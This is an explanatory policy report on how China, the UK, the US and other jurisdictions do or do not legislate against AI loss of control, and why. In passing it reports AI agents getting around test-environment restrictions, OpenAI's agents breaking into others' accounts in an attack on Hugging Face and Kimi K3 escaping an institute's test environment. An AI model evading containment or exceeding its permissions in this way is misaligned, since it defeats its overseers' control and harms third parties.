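However, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A Chinese developer may therefore have a practical reason to take the framework's precautions, since its regulator could ask about them, but ignoring them would not in itself break the law.

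The same committee published guidelines on emergency response in September 2025. They sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and describe how a company should contain them, for example by suspending the service. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China notes that they do not mention loss of control. Companies could later use the same procedures for a model that escaped.

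### New guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, National Development and Reform Commission, and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026).

China's guidelines on AI agents call for the development of security tools to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines "require" developers to get better at these tasks, but the translated passage doesn't name who must develop the tools or set a deadline. The guidelines also list "loss of operational control" as a risk to guard against, alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. The provisions on security set no penalties.

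The guidelines are more practical about who makes decisions. They distinguish decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone, over which the user keeps the final say. These categories stop helping when an agent exceeds its permissions, which is when loss of control begins.

For sensitive sectors, the guidelines direct regulators to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Of these measures, a recall is the closest to a shutdown order. But the guidelines require regulators to act in accordance with existing laws and standards, so the legal power to recall an agent must come from outside the guidelines.

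More detailed standards may follow. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, describes a major standards body's report on agent safety, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

### Will China pass a law on loss of control?

China's leadership has asked in general terms for a law on loss of control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects statements suggesting China would cooperate on AI risk and leaves out evidence on the other side. But Xi's list reappears almost word for word in version 3.0 of the framework two months later, which suggests officials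 took it seriously.

Other evidence suggests that a binding rule is not close. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think people can restrain agents by limiting their computing power, spending and permissions, or by shutting them down. The later attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, because OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their test environment.

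A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500 notes that it has not published an official draft. Scholars have also written model laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a licensing system for high-risk AI and separate duties for foundation models, which largely overlap with general-purpose models. China's current texts are official but not binding, though it could pass one of the binding tests if legislators adopted those parts of the model law.

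### The UK and Singapore

The UK has no general AI statute. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

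A British law would probably come later. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. This order is defensible because a British law alone could not stop a model running abroad, but it leaves the government with little power of its own if negotiations are slow.

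The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments. The institute could publish its findings, but no AI statute let it order Moonshot to withdraw the model.

Singapore's position is similar. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends research on assessing loss-of-control risk and has a chapter on research into controlling highly capable systems. Singapore also published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes this framework as bottom-up, in contrast to China's.

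### Japan, India, Taiwan, Brazil and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not mention loss of control. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fines. Japan also led the G7's work on the voluntary Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023), which says developers should consider the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. India's AI Governance Guidelines (2025) list loss of control among the risks of AI, but they are also voluntary.

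Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, sets out principles such as human autonomy and safety, and leaves the detail to later rules. It does not appear to address loss of control.

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024, but the bill is still pending. The Senate's text includes duties for general-purpose systems with systemic risk. If those duties survive, Brazil could have a binding rule that may be broad enough to cover loss of control. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The Act did not mention loss of control.

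### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Neither country's AI law appears to set separate duties for the most powerful models, and both laws' principle of human control is too general to substitute for such duties.

Vietnam is still a borderline case. Its law includes a duty to repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. That duty could apply if a frontier model escaped and caused serious harm there, but it would not help before the harm occurred. Kazakhstan's general duty to manage risk is vaguer.

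### What do the international commitments require?

Governments that have no domestic rule on loss of control have often acknowledged the danger in international statements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States, recognised the problem of control that Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act later described in the same words. The declaration does not oblige any of them to legislate.

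Companies made the strongest promise to stop development. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, and nobody can enforce the promise directly. But if a large developer repeats the promise in the safety framework that California requires, the state can seek a penalty for breaking it.

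The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not mention loss of control. Countries that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but need not impose one. The convention binds only those countries, and it generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that the convention still covers a test like OpenAI's, since the agents broke into other people's accounts.

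Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts might help a victim like Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner, but the Paris Call does not require anyone to halt a model.

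The claim that few jurisdictions outside the EU address loss of control is therefore right about binding law and wrong about official concern.

| Jurisdiction or agreement | Closest text | What must anyone do about loss of control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Report it if it injures or kills someone | Binding and named |
| EU | AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Binding and possibly broad enough |
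| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Manage risks above a compute threshold | Binding and possibly broad enough |
| China | Framework 3.0 and agent guidelines | Nothing enforceable | Official but not binding |
| UK | Prime minister's call for an agreement | Nothing yet | Official but not binding |
| Singapore | Singapore Consensus | Nothing, because it sets research priorities | Official but not binding |
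| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Nothing enforceable | Official but not binding |
| Japan | Hiroshima Process code | Nothing enforceable | Official but not binding |
| Vietnam | Duty to respond to serious incidents | Repair, suspend or withdraw a system after serious harm | Nothing specific, but borderline |
| Kazakhstan | Principle of human control | Manage risk in general | Nothing specific |
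| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Nothing while the bill is pending | Nothing specific in force |
| Canada | Lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Nothing | Nothing specific in force |
| Seoul commitments | Company promises | Stop if risks are intolerable, by the company's own definition | Not binding |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties on states that ratify | Manage risks to rights and consider bans | Binding on those states, and possibly broad enough |
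| Paris Call | Promises by countries and companies | Share alerts and allow some outside testing | Not binding |

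## Why do so few laws outside the EU address loss of control?

At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that people might have problems controlling advanced AI. Outside the EU, only South Korea and a few US states have since passed binding rules on the most capable models. Legislatures rarely record why they left something out of a law, so the causes must partly be inferred. One way to judge the seven explanations in the table is to compare their predictions with which places did and didn't legislate.

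| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Older templates | Countries that extend data protection or product safety law leave loss of control out | South Korea followed the EU's high-risk rules and still added a duty for very large models |
| Location | Places with frontier developers legislate and others do not | The UK is home to Google DeepMind and has no AI statute |
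| Competition | Governments that see AI as a race avoid binding rules | South Korea is spending heavily to compete, and legislated |
| Industry influence | Costly duties disappear from bills and cheap ones survive | Illinois kept a mandatory annual audit |
| Doubt about the risk | Governments that take the danger seriously legislate | The UK's prime minister warns of the danger but is in no hurry for a bill |
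| Substitution | Governments with safety institutes or voluntary commitments do not legislate | South Korea has both an institute and a law |
| Reliance on others | Small states leave frontier models to the EU and the US | None stands out, but there is little direct evidence for it either |

### Templates and the people who write them

Data protection law covers decisions about people and product safety law covers particular uses, so neither leads naturally to a rule about a model that escapes during a test. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and built it around uses of AI. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to modify the Act to deal with generative models.

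For a long time, lawmakers also had no other template to copy. Phillips-Robins and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, write in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. South Africa's 2013 privacy law followed a European text that was 18 years old, so by that standard other countries have had little time to copy a bill from 2024.

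Legislatures that watch each other can copy laws much faster. New York's original RAISE Act differed markedly from California's SB 53, but lawmakers brought it into line within months. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. According to CSIS, California was also the first state to add loss of control to the risks covered by a frontier AI bill, followed by New York, Illinois and, in a pending bill, Massachusetts.

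CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model to US states and argues that the American and European texts developed together because many of the same people worked on them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, shortly after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many of the same civil society groups, some with the same funders, took part in both the US and the EU, and the same few developers commented on all of the texts.

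CSIS adds that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from this process, but does not discuss why. This suggests that loss of control got into law where these experts and groups were involved in the drafting. That would fit Kazakhstan and Vietnam, but not the UK, which hosted the first AI safety summit, or Singapore, which regularly brings safety researchers together. Contact with the experts seems to influence what a frontier law contains more than whether a country passes one.

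Timing may matter too. The EU and South Korea passed their AI laws in 2024. Japan, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Vietnam passed theirs in 2025, when governments were talking more about investment, and none of those four laws has a rule specific to loss of control. By February 2025, as CSIS notes, the international "safety" summit had become the AI Action Summit, and India hosted the next one as the AI Impact Summit. The British and American safety institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. Still, six laws are too few to prove much, and California passed a law that does address loss of control in 2025.

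### Where the developers are

A country with no frontier AI developers may see little point in regulating them. Its officials cannot inspect laboratories abroad, and a developer might lose very few customers if the country banned its model.

| | Home to a leading developer? | Government safety institute? | Binding rule on frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, several | No | Yes |
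| New York and Illinois | No | No | Yes |
| US federal government | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Not at the frontier | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No |

Location alone predicts very little here. China, which is also home to several leading developers, has no binding rule on frontier models either.

New York and Illinois are the most useful cases because their leverage comes from customers that developers would find hard to lose. The EU's power to remove a model from its market works the same way. Market size is therefore a better version of this explanation. It could explain why Kazakhstan has not tried to regulate American developers, but not why India and Japan, which have enough customers to matter to any developer, have settled for voluntary guidance.

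### Why the US federal government opposes state laws

Most frontier AI developers are American, so the US federal government has more leverage over them than anyone else. But it has no binding law on loss of control and has spent much of the past two years trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a later attempt in Congress to block such laws also failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at these laws (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. He also describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI.

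A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order uses indirect pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies must consider giving certain grants only to states that do not pass or enforce such laws.
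- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The only state law the order names is Colorado's, which it criticises for banning algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a draft leaked in November had also criticised California's SB 53. The final order could still affect SB 53, because it tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure and reporting law.

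In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that federal law bar states from regulating AI development, because such development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. It also recommended that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. These recommendations are not binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes.

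The point about interstate effects is fair. A model trained in California can do harm in Ohio, and a national rule would deal with that better than 50 state rules. But the document proposes no such rule for frontier models. It proposes only that national security agencies be able to understand what the models can do and plan for any concerns, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

If Congress enacted the recommendations as written, it would probably override SB 53's duties on loss of control without replacing them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving, because the White House would let states keep enforcing general laws, including consumer protection laws.

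Congress has not enacted any laws on loss of control. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the White House was offering to support online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly legislating anyway, though more narrowly than before, because governors had considered earlier bills too onerous for the industry. Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. Federal opposition may have discouraged some states, but it has not stopped the most determined ones.

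### The shift in tone after the 2026 incidents

The administration first wavered on its position in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was considering an executive order requiring that such models be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government their models before release.

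The government took a much tougher step on 12 June, when it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The restriction limited who could use the models and had nothing to do with whether Anthropic could control them.

In September the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, report that Trump replied that critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". On social media he called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country "our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

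American leaders most often cite competition with China, but that may not be their only reason. If fear of falling behind were the only obstacle, Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping would have been a good opportunity to propose limits on both countries. Before the summit, however, Trump said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That suggests a dislike of regulation itself, at least on the American side.

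By November Trump sounded more flexible, though so far his policy has changed less than his tone. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). China has many binding rules on AI, but none appears to mention loss of control, so he was close to right on this subject. Ten days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

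Some members of Congress want to go further. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks that could produce a federal standard.

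A government can treat AI as a race and still pass a law on it, as South Korea has. According to ITIF, the country more than tripled its AI budget, from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026, the year its AI Basic Act took effect. But the Act's fines are small, and the government has suspended most of them for at least a year. Competition may therefore do more to weaken AI laws than to prevent them.

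### What companies opposed

American bills are published in several drafts, so readers can see which provisions lawmakers removed. CSIS finds that none of the newer frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan brought back the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. New York's lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluations after "fierce opposition", and they also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. California's lawmakers added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

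Most of the duties that survived are things leading developers already did, such as publishing a safety framework. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards its mild approach once one large state had adopted it.

This is good evidence that companies had influence, but not proof. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics of SB 1047 other than companies worried about the shutdown rule's effect on open-source development, and about surveillance, because the bill would have required cloud companies to monitor their customers. Lawmakers might have dropped some of these provisions even if no company had complained. The drafts also don't show how the Indian or Japanese governments reached their decisions.

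More importantly, industry influence better explains why laws are weak than why they don't exist. State lawmakers added loss of control to the list of risks in the same period that they removed the duties companies disliked. A developer can easily describe how it would handle a model that evades control, but a duty to switch the model off could deprive it of its main product.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk all said they supported a coordinated slowdown, but Congress still did not act. That would be hard to explain if companies simply got whatever they asked for. One possible explanation is that a slowdown companies arrange among themselves is very different from a law that binds them. Another is that the industry is divided. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* called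 the December 2025 order a policy win for the technology leaders who had pressed for it, while Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would let the government block a model's release.

### Does loss of control merit a law?

Some experts and officials think loss of control doesn't need legislation, or that other problems should come first. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, known for an influential paper on the dangers of language models, argued that warnings about hypothetical future AI distract from harms companies are already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. That argument has some force for a legislature with limited time, since someone wrongly refused a loan needs help now.

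In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI largely by familiar means, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They also warn that drastic restrictions on who may build powerful models could concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less resilient when something goes wrong.

People can also accept the danger but doubt that legislators can write a useful rule about it. ITIF argues that the computing power used in training does not reliably predict risk, and that South Korea should drop its computing-power threshold. ITIF wants the country's AI safety institute to test models after release and publish the failures it finds, which would base oversight on how models behave in practice. But tests after release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

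After that attack, it is hard to dismiss loss of control as speculation. The main question now is whether an escape could become catastrophic before people contained it. Sceptics can point out that the July attack injured nobody and that a better-isolated test environment might have prevented it. Supporters of legislation can respond that OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible, and that later agents will be more capable.

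The two sides also differ over how much existing law can do. Computer crime and nuisance law can punish a developer or compensate a victim after a break-in, but neither requires a developer to check beforehand that it can contain its model. This gap is the strongest reason for a specific duty, even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

In the US, doubt about the risk comes partly from distrust of the people who warn about it. Alarm grew in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and published a warning about world-ending consequences. Romoser and colleagues report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused Coxon of coordinating with nonprofit groups that Republicans see as hostile to the industry. Coxon denied it. Republicans disagree about the danger. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to take the lead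 on rules.

China and the UK take the danger of loss of control seriously but still have no binding rule on it, which suggests that doubt is not the main obstacle. However, the attack on Hugging Face was only five months ago, and few legislatures pass laws that quickly.

### Institutes and promises in place of law

A government that funds a safety institute and has collected promises from companies may feel it has already acted. The UK, Singapore and the US federal government have all done both. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

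Voluntary restraint sometimes works. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was consistent with the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently. It also cites a tracker that grades companies on how well they keep the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

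It is hard to tell whether safety institutes are a reason some governments have not passed laws on loss of control. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute and also imposes a safety duty for the largest systems, so a country can have both. Some governments may have set up institutes because they had already decided against a law and still wanted to act. In that case, the institute took the place of a law but does not explain why the government decided against one.

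### Relying on other countries' rules

Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so smaller states may reason that a model tested for the EU has in effect been tested for everyone. This is plausible, but it is an inference about motives. Smaller states would also leave frontier models out of their laws if they lacked the leverage to influence developers.

The protection would also be incomplete, because the European Commission can remove a model only from the EU market. Other countries cannot count on the US to consider their interests either, as the June restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed.

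### Which explanations fit best?

The reasons vary by country. In most countries without frontier developers, drafters probably left out loss of control because templates for regulating it were new, while older European texts were already at hand. These drafters also had little contact with the people writing frontier rules and could not expect a distant developer to change its behaviour for their sake. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of laws, because few of these governments have explained their choices.

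The evidence about the US is much more direct. American leaders openly cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate, and state legislators removed costly duties from drafts of their bills as companies objected. The UK's lack of a law is the hardest to explain. The country has a leading developer, an expert institute and a prime minister who is worried about losing control of AI, so the most likely reasons are substitution and a preference for international agreement.

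Two upcoming decisions could change this assessment. If Brazil, which has no leading developer, enacts its bill with the duties for general-purpose systems intact, weak leverage will look less important as a reason for the lack of laws elsewhere. Industry influence will also look less important if California passes a shutdown power in 2027 over the developers' objections.
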